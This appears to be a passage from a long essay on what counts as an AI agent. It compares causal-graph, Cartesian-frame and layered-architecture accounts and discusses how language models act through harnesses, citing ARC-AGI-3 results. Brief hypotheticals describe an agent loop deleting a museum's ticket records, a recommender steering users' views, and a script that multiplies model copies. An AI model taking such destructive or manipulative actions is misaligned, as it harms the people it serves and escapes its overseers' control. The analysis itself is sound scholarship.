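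But prediction cannot settle every choice of boundary. We can describe the page and its user as one agent, or the user as an agent and the page as a tool in her environment. Both descriptions include the same person, program and heater, so they predict the same temperatures. The formal methods for drawing boundaries that Abel and colleagues mention do not obviously help either. One is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Once we know those variables, the inside of the system gives no further information about the outside. The number typed in and the word displayed form a blanket around the page, and everything the user senses and does forms another around her and the page together, so both boundaries are legitimate.

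Even when prediction favours one frame, which one it favours depends on what someone wants to predict. A programmer looking for a fault needs to know which word the page will display for each number, but she doesn't need to know whether anyone owns a heater. A landlord who pays for the heating needs to know what the tenants do with the advice. The frame must also be practical to use. A description of every molecule in the house would in principle predict the temperature better than either of these, but nobody could use it. Poole and Mackworth similarly call goals a modelling assumption, and say it may be appropriate to treat a dog as having purposes for some applications but not for others. On this view, some frames serve a given purpose much better than others, so the choice is not arbitrary. But this approach can't answer someone who asks whether the page is *really* an agent and has no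 further purpose in asking.

The most useful frame may also be one without agents. Critics of the agent model accept that it suits many systems, such as a program that plays video games, but warn against relying on it alone. Someone with only one model of a system can easily mistake features of the model for features of the system. One such feature is the separation between a decision rule and everything that connects it to the world. An engineer who concentrates on the rule may neglect the sensors and actuators and build something fragile. For example, the designer of the web page might check the comparison with 20 carefully but forget that some visitors have Fahrenheit thermometers. A visitor in a room at 50°F (10°C) would enter 50 and see "off".

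Another feature is the assumption that an agent's policy stays fixed while its environment changes. This is reasonable for the wall thermostat, which will follow the same rule for years, but less so for the page and its user. After a week of visits, she will probably have noticed that the page always displays "on" below 20°, and she will operate the heater without checking it. Her policy has changed because of what she read on the page, and the page is no longer part of any agent in her house, although its program has not changed.

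## Layers of a robot and parts of a learning system

The web page took its input from a person and returned its output to her. Inside a robot or a learning program, many processes exchange input and output only with other components, and can affect the outside world only through them. Such a process might be an agent, a part of an agent, or neither.

### Layers with their own sensors

Franklin and Graesser hold that an agent's subroutines need not be agents, for the same reasons a payroll program is not one. But they think an agent can contain smaller agents, which they call subagents. One of their examples is Rodney Brooks's mobile robot Herbert, whose control system is a stack of layers (a "subsumption architecture"). Each layer senses the surroundings and acts on them to perform its own task, so each is an agent by their definition.

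Sumpy, a program that Franklin wrote with two colleagues to manage the files on a computer, has the same kind of structure. Wanderer moves from folder to folder, Compressor compresses files, Back-Up makes copies, and Sleepy puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part runs continuously with its own simple agenda and has access to sensors, such as the command that lists the files in a folder, and to actions, such as the command that moves to another folder. There is also feedback, because the next listing shows different files after Wanderer moves. Franklin and Graesser therefore count Sumpy both as one agent and as a system of four agents.

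Sumpy's four layers hardly communicate, but some can suppress the actions of the layers below them. Franklin and Graesser ask whether Wanderer is autonomous if Compressor can stop it. They answer that a person in jail or in a lift has also lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous, because any environment limits what an agent can do. They therefore treat Compressor as part of Wanderer's environment, although both are parts of Sumpy.

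Müller, Pischel and Thiel call a system horizontally layered if every layer can sense and act, as in Herbert and Sumpy. In a vertically layered system, only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts. For example, a robot's lowest layer might turn camera pictures into a map, a middle layer might plan a route, and the highest layer might drive the wheels. Franklin and Graesser think such a system is unlikely to divide into subagents. Comparing the parts on their own supports this view. Compressor could still compress the files in its current folder if someone deleted the other three parts of Sumpy, whereas the route planner alone would receive no maps and could not move the wheels.

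However, if Compressor can be part of Wanderer's environment, the other two layers can be part of the planner's. The planner then senses maps and acts by issuing routes, which affect the maps it receives later because they determine where the robot goes. To exclude the planner, Franklin and Graesser would have to require that an agent not need anything else to supply its input or use its output. They discuss this requirement but leave it out of their definition. Without it, the contrast between the two kinds of layering holds only if nothing inside the robot counts as environment.

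A system made up entirely of agents may also not be an agent itself. Franklin and Graesser describe scheduling programs that meet to arrange an appointment for their users and then disperse, perhaps never to form the same group again. Each program is an agent, but the group doesn't last long enough to be one. By contrast, Marvin Minsky explained intelligence as the work of many "mental agents", each doing something so simple that it needs no thought. Franklin and Graesser suspect that some or many of these would not meet their definition of an agent.

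### Looking for agents in a causal graph

A diagram of the layers shows which of them have sensors, but not whether any layer would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues use that adaptation test to search a whole system for agents, without deciding beforehand how many there are or where they begin and end. The search has four steps:

1. **Add mechanism variables.** For each ordinary variable, add another that describes the rule by which it depends on its causes.
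2. **Find the links.** To learn whether one variable directly affects another, hold all the rest fixed, change the first and see whether the second changes. Repeat this for every pair.
3. **Pick out the terminal links.** A link from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two checks. V's rule must still respond to changes in W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects anything.
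4. **Label the variables.** If there is such a link, V is a decision and W is a utility, meaning something that the decision serves for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that terminal links connect belong to the same agent.

In the example of the mouse on the ice, the ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, the mouse does best to aim away from the side where the cheese usually is, so the ice affects its decision rule. But if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to respond to the ice. The link from the cheese's location to the decision rule is terminal, but the link from the ice is not, because the mouse's position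 matters only as a means of getting the cheese.

Changing a mechanism is different from changing what happens on one occasion. If an experimenter pushes the mouse to the left once, its rule stays the same. To change a mechanism, she alters the ice in every round, so that the mouse can learn about the change, and waits until its behaviour settles.

The procedure can also find that a system contains no agents. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, but no mechanism responds to any other. An information pipeline whose stages all follow fixed rules has the same form, so none of its stages counts as a decision.

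### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning system with two parts. The critic forecasts the reward for each available action, and the actor uses the forecasts to choose one. Suppose the system steers a delivery robot that can take the left corridor, for a reward of 3, or the quicker right corridor, for a reward of 5.

| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
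| Q | the critic's forecasts | 3 for left, 5 for right |
| A | the actor's choice | right |
| S | the state that results | a quick delivery |
| R | the reward | 5 |
| Y | the forecast for the chosen action | 5 |
| W | the critic's score, −(R − Y)² | 0 |

Kenton and colleagues assume that the actor follows the critic's advice, so the actor's utility is Y. The critic's utility is W, which is highest when the critic's forecast for the chosen action matches the reward.

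Now suppose building works slow down the right corridor and someone clears the left one, so the rewards swap. If the critic's forecasts stay the same, the actor still goes right, because the forecast for that corridor is still 5. The critic's rule, unlike the actor's, responds directly to how the corridors work. With a forecast of 5 and a reward of 3, the critic's score falls to −(3 − 5)² = −4, and the critic can bring it back to 0 by forecasting 5 for left and 3 for right. The actor then turns left, but only because the forecasts have changed.

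The terminal links connect A with Y and Q with W. Since no terminal link joins the two pairs, the actor and the critic are separate agents with different utilities. The critic's rule may also respond to changes in how Y depends on the forecasts, but only because Y affects the critic's score, just as the mouse's position affects its chance of getting the cheese.

Neither part's utility is the reward, although people build such systems to obtain rewards. In the original building, suppose the critic forecasts a reward of 3 for going left and 2 for going right. The actor goes left and receives 3. The critic's score is 0, the highest possible, and the actor has taken the action with the higher forecast, so neither could do better by its own measure. But the right corridor would have given a reward of 5. Engineers can avoid this by making the actor occasionally try other actions, so that the critic's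 score also depends on its forecasts for those actions.

Treating only the critic as an agent leads to a mistake that Christiano pointed out to the researchers in 2019. In a graph drawn this way, the state and the reward do not lie on the path from the critic's forecasts to its score. Someone using a standard analysis of incentives would then conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either, which is plainly wrong in practice. Kenton and colleagues reply that their procedure would have identified the actor as an agent too, but add that researchers still need a way to analyse incentives that captures what the two agents influence jointly.

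The paper also gives a simpler graph of the same system, which omits the forecasts and scores and contains one agent that chooses an action to get the reward. It calls both graphs accurate, though one is less detailed. However, a system stuck at 3 fits only the detailed graph, because a single agent pursuing reward would go right. The simpler graph therefore describes the system well only when the critic's forecasts are good enough.

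The procedure works less well when two agents have the same utility. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps a person and receives the same utility as she does. Only the person knows what she wants, and the robot has to learn it from what she does. The procedure attributes their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and suggest that what each party can remember might help to separate them. The error matters for components of a system because engineers often train several of them towards one goal.

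### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant developed a method that starts from what each part of a system *could* do. A Cartesian frame is a matrix with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and an outcome in each cell (Garrabrant, 2020, *Cartesian Frames*, slides). The paper *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) uses the notation (A, E, ·), where a · e is the outcome when the agent takes option a and the environment is in state e. Each frame is one way to divide the world into an agent and an environment, and the same events may fit many frames.

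Suppose a factory press runs only while two workers, Rosa and Tom, each hold down a button. If Rosa is the agent, Tom is part of her environment.

| | Tom holds his button | Tom lets go |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa holds her button** | runs | stands still |
| **Rosa lets go** | stands still | stands still |

Garrabrant defines three powers:

- An agent can *ensure* something if it is true in every cell of at least one row.
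- An agent can *prevent* something if it is false in every cell of at least one row.
- An agent *controls* something if it can both ensure and prevent it.

Rosa can prevent the press from running by letting go, but she can't ensure that it runs, because Tom may let go. So she doesn't control whether it runs.

If someone tapes down Rosa's button, only the top row is left. She can no longer prevent the press from running, and she still can't ensure that it runs. If someone removes her button, only the bottom row is left. The press is then certain to stand still, so in Garrabrant's sense she "ensures" this, but she can't prevent it. An agent with one option never controls anything, because its only row would have to make the same thing true in every cell to ensure it and false in every cell to prevent it, which is impossible if the row has at least one cell.

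A system may also have several options that make no difference. If an electrician rewires the press to respond only to Tom, Rosa can still press her button or let go, but the two rows are identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, so she effectively has one option. Similarly, the greenhouse program with the broken cable still chooses settings, but none of them affects the temperature, so all its rows are the same.

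Whether two rows are the same depends on how much detail the outcomes include. If each outcome also records the position of Rosa's button, her rows differ even after the rewiring, and she controls that position. Recording less detail can remove differences. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who may ask for chocolate, and who otherwise gets an apple or an orange. If we record only how much he enjoys the snack, and he likes both fruits equally, the apple and orange outcomes become the same in the matrix.

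Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent observes whether something is true if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of taking one when the thing is true and the other when it is false. An agent with only one option always meets this condition, because the two options are then the same. This has the strange result that an agent that can do nothing counts as observing everything. The definition concerns what an agent can base its choices on, not whether any information reaches it.

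Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the agent can choose freely among the rows. The matrix doesn't show that anyone really has a choice. Swapping the rows and columns gives another frame, in which the former environment is the agent. This is harmless for Rosa and Tom, since both are people, but we could equally write a matrix in which the weather "chooses" between rain and sun. A frame describes the powers a part has if we regard that part as an agent.

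### Subagents with fewer options and members of a team

In Garrabrant's theory, one agent can be a subagent of another in two ways. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver choosing among three roads, each valued by how much she would enjoy it. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun. The highway is always worth 5, and the country road is always worth 6. If she promises not to take the country road, the driver after the promise is an additive subagent of the driver before it. The promise lowers the value she can ensure in any weather from 6 to 5.

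A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team. Rosa and Tom together have four combinations of buttons and control whether the press runs. To get Rosa's frame from the team's, we move Tom's choice into the environment. In general, the outcome is a function f(x, y, z) of one member's choice x, the rest of the team's choice y, and the state z of the surroundings.

| | Chosen by the agent | Left to the environment |
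|---|---|---|
| Whole team | x and y | z |
| One member | x | y and z |

*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* says that additive subagents have fewer options, while multiplicative subagents have "less refined options". Rosa's option of letting go covers two combinations of buttons, because it leaves Tom's choice open.

A stage in an information pipeline is a multiplicative subagent of the whole pipeline if we treat each stage's rule as a choice. If an engineer can choose the rule for each stage, the pipeline's options are all the combinations of rules. The frame for one stage has only that stage's rules as rows, and the other stages' rules are part of its environment, just as Tom is part of Rosa's. A department is likewise a multiplicative subagent of its company. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a personal assistant may be a subagent of both the sales department and the company, but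 not of the finance department.

They also prove that every subagent relation combines these two forms. Suppose some children can play either baseball or football. If they choose football, the football team is an additive subagent of the original group, because it has given up the options baseball offered. Alice, a member of the team, is then a multiplicative subagent of it. Her options and her environment both differ from those she would have had as a baseball player. Every subagent relation can be described in this order, with the group first making a commitment and a member then acting within it, though the order may seem less natural in other cases.

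### A ranking routine in a news feed

The three methods can give different results for the same component. Suppose a news feed has a collector, a ranking routine and a page builder. When a reader opens the feed, the collector gathers articles. The ranking routine estimates how likely the reader is to click on each one and puts the most likely first. The page builder removes anything she has already read and displays the first remaining article.

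Under Franklin and Graesser's approach, the ranking routine is probably part of an agent. It is in the middle of a vertically layered system, where it receives articles from the collector and sends an ordered list to the page builder. It stops after each list until the feed calls it again. The feed as a whole can be an agent because it displays articles, records clicks, runs for as long as people use it, and affects which clicks it will record later. If programmers let the ranking routine monitor clicks itself and rearrange the page continuously, it would become more like one of Sumpy's parts and could count as a subagent.

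This verdict assumes that the readers are the environment. If the collector and the page builder also count as part of the environment, the ranking routine senses and acts even in its original position. Its output may also affect its later input, for example if the collector looks for more articles like those that readers clicked on yesterday. The main remaining objection would be that the routine stops between lists.

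The result of Kenton and colleagues' method depends on how the company trains the routine. Suppose readers' tastes change so that they click mostly on recipes. If the company trained the routine last year and has left it unchanged since, its rule stays the same, so the method does not label the routine's output a decision. The routine alone is not an agent, and on this evidence it is not part of one either.

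Suppose instead that the company retrains the routine every night to predict clicks accurately. Its rule now adapts to readers' new tastes. An experimenter can test whether it adapts in order to get clicks by making the page builder shuffle the list, so that the ranking no longer affects what anyone sees. The routine still learns to assign recipes a higher probability of a click, because readers still click on them and the training still rewards accurate predictions. So clicks are not its utility. If the graph also includes a variable for prediction error, the routine, like the critic, is an agent that aims at accuracy.

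A third company might try different ranking rules each night and keep whichever gets the most clicks. Shuffling the list would remove any reason to prefer one rule to another, so the routine would stop adapting to readers' tastes. The routine is therefore an agent with clicks as its utility. But if the company trains the collector in the same way and for the same clicks, the procedure groups the two together. The ranking routine is then part of an agent, unless grouping them is a mistake, as it was with the person and her robot.

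As with the thermostat and its designers, these verdicts depend on whether the training counts as part of the routine. During the day, even the third company's routine follows a fixed rule.

The source of the data also matters. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme views by having them optimise for the clicks a user model predicts instead of actual clicks. If the designers fit the model to records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations, it will reflect how those recommendations changed people's opinions. A change in how easily people are influenced would then change the predictions, which would change the choice of articles. Kenton and colleagues see this as a sign that the system is still influencing people in a goal-directed way. If the designers obtained the model by another method, this link might be absent.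 The ordinary causal graph is the same in both cases, and the difference appears only in the links between mechanisms.

For a Cartesian frame, suppose the collector has found one article about politics and one about football, and the reader may already have read the politics article.

| | She has read neither | She has read the politics article |
|---|---|---|
| **Politics first** | politics appears | football appears |
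| **Football first** | football appears | football appears |

The ranking routine is in Rosa's position. It can ensure that football appears, but not that politics does. It is a multiplicative subagent of the feed, so it is part of an agent if the feed is an agent. This assumes that the routine could produce either order. Once the company fixes the rule, and so the order of these two articles, only one row is left and the routine controls nothing. The company had both options before it fixed the rule, so the fixed version is an additive subagent of the earlier one.

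The frame also depends on which outcomes we record. If we record only how many minutes the reader spends on the feed, and she would spend five on either article, the two rows are identical. If we record whether she clicks, the routine can't ensure a click, because she may always close the page. Even a ranking that raised the chance of a click from 1% to 99% would not ensure one. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities to the theory as future work. Without probabilities, a frame leaves out most of a news feed's influence.

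| Method | Ranking routine | Verdict | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | gets its list from the collector | part of an agent | only readers count as environment |
| Layers | monitors clicks and rearranges the page | agent | goals set by programmers count as its own |
| Causal graph | unchanged since last year | neither | its past training is not part of it |
| Causal graph | retrained for accuracy | agent aiming at accuracy | the graph includes the prediction error |
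| Causal graph | retrained for clicks | agent aiming at clicks | its nightly training is part of it |
| Causal graph | retrained for clicks with the collector | part of an agent | parts with one utility form one agent |
| Cartesian frame | could produce either order | part of an agent | the choice is real, and outcomes name the article |
| Cartesian frame | can produce only one order | neither, since it controls nothing | an agent must control something |

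The last assumption adds to Garrabrant's theory, which calls the set of rows an agent regardless of how many there are. It is also very strict. Rosa doesn't control whether the press runs, but nobody would say she plays no part in running it. A milder rule would require at least two rows that differ, and both Rosa and the flexible ranking routine would meet it.

"Neither" can also mislead when another part of the system adapts. Suppose the company leaves the ranking routine unchanged but retrains the collector to get more clicks. The collector may learn which articles the routine puts first and supply more of those that readers click on. In the causal graph, the collector's choice is a decision, the clicks are its utility, and the ranking is an ordinary variable on the path between them. For the collector, the ranking routine is like a robot's wheels in that it makes no decisions, but the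 collector would need retraining if someone replaced it with a different routine.

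## A language model called by other software

The same language model can take many positions in other software, whereas the ranking routine had one position in one news feed. This is because the model turns text into more text, and many programs can supply text and use what the model produces. Suppose the ticket form on a small museum's website stops working. The museum's webmaster could ask a language model what might be wrong. She could build the model into a program that sorts the site's error reports. Or she could let a program run the model's output as commands on the server until the form works again.

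### A single call

In the first arrangement, the webmaster pastes an error message into a chat window. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Another program, the sampler, picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, calls this autoregression. After a few hundred rounds, the screen shows an answer stating that a file the form needs is missing.

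Even a single call therefore contains a loop. If we draw the boundary around the model and count the text as its environment, each output affects the next input, as it did for the chess program whose screen had failed. But nothing on the museum's server changes until the webmaster restores the file. Like the user of the thermostat page, she decides whether to make the change and makes it herself.

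If the user asks a second question, the model has kept nothing from the first. Waites (2026) explains in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* that the code that calls the model stores the conversation and sends all of it back with each new message, though the user sees only the new message go in and a reply come out. In the notation for policies, the calling code carries out *remember* and the model carries out *command*.

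### A fixed stage of a pipeline

In the second arrangement, a program sends each night's error reports to the model one at a time and instructs it to answer "urgent" or "routine". Another program phones the webmaster about the urgent ones and files the rest.

The model's output now has an effect before anybody reads it, because a telephone rings at three in the morning. The programmer who wrote the pipeline supplied that effect by deciding in advance what happens after each answer, so the model's output can only select one of two branches. Each report arrives in a new call to the model, so the model has no memory of earlier reports. Its answer about one report normally makes no difference to the next, although if the webmaster gets up and repairs the form, the reports about it stop. The payroll program is in a similar position, with a similar exception.

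### A loop

In the third arrangement, the webmaster types "make the ticket form work again" and starts a program that sends the model this goal and a list of permitted commands. The model outputs a command, perhaps one that prints the server's log. The program runs it, adds the result to the text it sent, and calls the model again. If the log shows that a file is missing, the next command may restore it, and the one after that may make a test booking. The loop stops when the model outputs a message that the work is finished or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

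Programmers call the surrounding program a *harness*. It sends the model its input, carries out the commands in its output, and determines how much of the earlier text the model receives next time.

| | Single call | Fixed stage | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | webmaster | programmer | webmaster |
| Effect on the world | webmaster, if she follows the answer | second program | harness, by running commands |
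| Feedback | webmaster, if she reports back | webmaster, if she makes a repair | harness, by returning results |
| Memory | calling code | none between reports | harness |
| Choice of the next step | webmaster | programmer, in advance | model, from the permitted commands |

The model supplies only one entry in this table, the choice of the next step in the loop. But that choice makes a large difference, because nobody specified the sequence of repairs in advance.

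Managing memory takes more work in the loop than in the other arrangements, because the text eventually grows too long for the model to process. Many harnesses then replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Waites tested this by setting the threshold so low that one message triggered it, and a second model reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. When he asked whether compaction had occurred, the reply was no, and it described the summary as a briefing that the system had provided at the start. The reply was correct after he added a line to the input giving the number of compactions. A harness can therefore rewrite the model's entire input, and the model's outputs will reflect that it did so only if the harness also supplies a record of it. Waites still counts the history as part of the agent, but not the program that shortens it.

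### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

The programmer Simon Willison collects definitions of "agent" on his weblog. In May 2025, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop". A tool is any outside function that the model's output can call. Willison's own version adds "to achieve a goal". Solomon Hykes offered "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. All three definitions exclude the single call and the sorting of error reports. OpenAI's definition of October 2025, a system that can work independently on behalf of the user, does not include a loop. Willison finds it vague, and it could include the sorting program, which works all night without supervision.

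Running in a loop may not be enough to make a program an agent. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and says they work in environments that nobody has fully specified. He distinguishes *executing* a policy from *generating* one. Some programs that manage groups of computers execute a policy. They run in a loop all day, comparing the current state with the desired one and applying corrections that a developer listed in advance. The museum's repair loop generates a policy, because its course of action did not exist before the webmaster stated the goal.

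Foster concedes that the model, like a thermostat, is a fixed function while it runs, since the same text always leads to the same probabilities. He distinguishes the two by how much their designers had to specify. A thermostat's designer wrote down what it should do at 18°, but nobody did that for the model and this missing file.

Erik Miehling and colleagues at IBM, in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, divide functional agency into three conditions, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

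- **Action generation.** The system uses information from its environment to produce actions that serve an objective.
- **Outcome model.** It represents how actions are related to outcomes.
- **Adaptation.** When that relation changes, its behaviour changes in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

They exclude a thermostat because they rate it as having no outcome model of its own and no adaptation. They give a language model a modest rating on all three. It has correlations between prompts and responses, and it adapts to the text in front of it without changing its parameters. In practice, they use "agent" for a language model with access to tools.

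The loop can affect whether the model meets the third condition. Suppose someone has altered the server so that the command for restoring a file deletes it instead. In a single call, the model would recommend the command and receive no sign that anything was wrong. In the loop, the next result would show that the file was gone, and a capable model would probably produce a different command. The finished policies that Kenton and colleagues discussed generally fail the adaptation test because their training is over. A language model has also finished training, but it can take in enough text for its input to include evidence of a change.

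In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, João Dias Ferreira argues that a model, a memory, some tools and a loop are not enough to make an agent, because a system could have them all and still be unable to tell whether an action is appropriate. He also requires perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a way to weigh what matters in the situation, organised so that the system acts when it should. He distinguishes the ability to carry out a task from the ability to judge whether anything needs doing. The museum's loop runs only when the webmaster starts it. Ferreira allows that a system that acts only when told can still be an agent, but he regards its agency as complete only if it can also judge whether anything needs doing. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

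Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, set no single threshold for agency and list seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They observe that people do not usually call image classifiers agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. The museum's sorting stage is such a classifier, even though its categories make a telephone ring. This usage seems to depend on the component's output, a label, and not on what other software does with it.

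### The model, the whole system or the people around it

One view is that the model is only a part of the agent. For Milička, a language model "is merely the world model". A thermostat has a very simple world model, in which turning on the switch warms the room, but it also has a sensor and a switch. A language model by itself has neither, and a person usually provides them. Milička distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates, such as a helpful assistant, and holds that the characters, rather than the model, behave like agents when they have access to the world. For Foster, the agent is the whole loop in which the model is embedded.

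In the museum's loop, though, the model outputs commands, and it is not obvious why a world model would do that. Perhaps it predicts what a competent engineer would type next. That explanation fits a model whose developers trained it only to continue existing text. It fits less well if they then rewarded it for commands that worked, since those may be commands that no engineer would have typed.

This suggests a second view, that training can make the model an agent before anyone connects it to anything. The essayist Gwern comes close to this view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which uses "Agent AIs" for autonomous systems that learned by reinforcement learning and "Tool AIs" for systems that only compute answers. Developers now train models to work in loops. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company trains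 its models to reason privately before they reply or call a tool, and to work with that reasoning still in the conversation. When the webmaster uses such a model for a single question, whatever it learned about pursuing tasks is still in its parameters. It is like the greenhouse program with the broken cable, whose ability to act was complete but blocked. A model that had learned only to continue text would have less of that ability.

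The two kinds of training are not sharply distinct. Gwern points out that GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents well because its training text was full of them. The view also implies, oddly, that a model trained extensively to pursue tasks would be an agent at the sorting stage while a simpler classifier would not, even if both gave the same answer to every report. Someone who defines agency by structure can accept this, as Dovetail accepts the isolated maximiser, but someone who defines it by behaviour cannot, at least if the answers to the reports are all there is to observe.

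A third view is that agency is a status people attribute to one another and to things, rather than a property of the model or the whole system. Timaite and Castelle argue for this view in *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 conference paper, and say that the status can vary with the observer and the social or legal setting. They cite a study in which some people experienced a chatbot as an agent and others did not. Their view differs from the relational definitions in the introduction because the relation here includes the people who hold someone responsible for what happened.

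Suppose the repair loop deletes the museum's records of sold tickets. If the museum says that "the agent" deleted them, it shifts blame away from the webmaster who gave the loop access and the company that sold the model. Timaite and Castelle think companies may have an incentive to promote the word "agent" for this reason. Their account explains why people argue over the word, but not why the loop issued that command, and the records are gone whether or not anybody regards the loop as an agent. To prevent a second deletion, an engineer still needs to know what the model received and what the harness allowed.

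### One model on two harnesses

A result from September 2026 shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for Astra, then OpenAI's newest model.

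The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. These two scores used different settings for how much the model reasons before each move, so the rows below give a fairer comparison.

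| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap is large at every setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra did better on the Provider Adapter than it did on the Standard harness at any setting.

OpenAI had found the same kind of effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

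These results show that performance depends on how people embed a model, but they don't show which part is the agent, because performance also depends on the model. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, so both the model and the harness differed.

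All the numbers in the table are consistent with treating either the whole system or the model as the agent. The better harness improved the agent's memory if the agent is the whole system, and its working conditions if the agent is the model. A person also does worse on a long puzzle when she can't keep her earlier reasoning, and we don't usually conclude from this that her notebook is part of the agent.

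The adaptation test doesn't separate the two either. If someone reversed a game's controls, the harness would follow the same rules as before. The model would change its moves, but only because the harness had returned the results of earlier ones.

In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. Counting only the model as the agent would leave out programs it had just written, but counting the whole system would again include parts that people supplied.

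### When something runs the text

The post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that a text output becomes an action as soon as something executes it. In its story, someone has built a model that only predicts text and has no wants, plans or memory. He asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it lists some online shops. When he asks for a better way, it outputs a short script. The script, if he ran it, would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

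He doesn't run the script, so nothing happens. According to the post, the model only had to be good at finding effective answers to produce it, and needed no hidden wish to become an agent. A program that puts more copies of the model to work is an effective answer. The part that makes the whole system act can be very crude, since it only has to "pump the optimality machine".

The post calls this first script an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. It falls short of Franklin and Graesser's standard because the script runs the code for each idea, which has an effect, but never returns the results to the model. Feedback comes only later in the story, when copies of the model write programs that check how much time remains and record one another's outputs.

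A critic in the comments objected to separating the ability to find good answers from agency. The critic wrote that it is "very misleading" to think of planning every step first and bringing in agency only to carry out the plan, because one has to keep thinking while acting. The author replied that the model in the story does produce its actions step by step, on demand, but that thinking of a good next action, given what has happened so far, is still different from being the agent that carries it out.

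The museum's loop supports part of each position. The model selects every command and the harness runs it, so different programs can do the selecting and the running, as the author says. But the model selects good commands only because it keeps receiving the results, which supports the critic. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also support the critic, since the same model chose much better moves when it kept more of what it had worked out while playing.

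### Why people connect models to actuators

The webmaster could keep the model from acting by reading each command and typing it in herself. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky's distinction between a tool, which calculates the best action and displays it, and an agent, which calculates the best action and executes it. A programmer can turn the tool into an agent by changing one instruction. Gwern argues that users will keep having reasons to make that change.

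One reason is that people want results more than advice. A driver uses Google Maps because she wants to reach her destination, and the museum wants a working form. Another reason is speed. Suppose the model takes 10 seconds to produce each command and the webmaster takes 50 to check it, for a total of one minute. Even an infinitely fast model would reduce the total only to 50 seconds, whereas removing the webmaster would reduce it to 10. Her checks also become less useful as models improve, because she finds fewer mistakes and may introduce some of her own. Gwern's example is chess between teams of people and programs, where human errors increasingly decided games from about 2007.

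The other main reason is that acting improves the model's answers. A model that can print the server's log can get the information it needs instead of guessing from what the webmaster pasted. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which may take a lot of experience.

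Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, and a museum that could lose its ticket records has a reason to keep the webmaster's check. But the argument still shows that whether a model is merely a predictor can depend on a decision its developers do not control. This also limits the Scientist AI proposal.

### The legal definition

The European Union's AI Act avoids the question of which part is the agent because it regulates "AI systems", and its definition of them does not require agency. Article 3(1), as given in Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some level of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions,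 "can influence physical or virtual environments".

The definition therefore covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, regardless of who carries them out. All three of the webmaster's arrangements appear to qualify. The single answer is content or a recommendation that can influence the server through her, the sorting stage produces classifications that cause a telephone to ring, and the loop produces commands. The definition covers outputs that "can" have an influence, so an answer counts even if she ignores it. Unlike Franklin and Graesser's definition, this one does not require the influence to return to the system. A printed tide table would still not qualify, because it receives no input and infers nothing.

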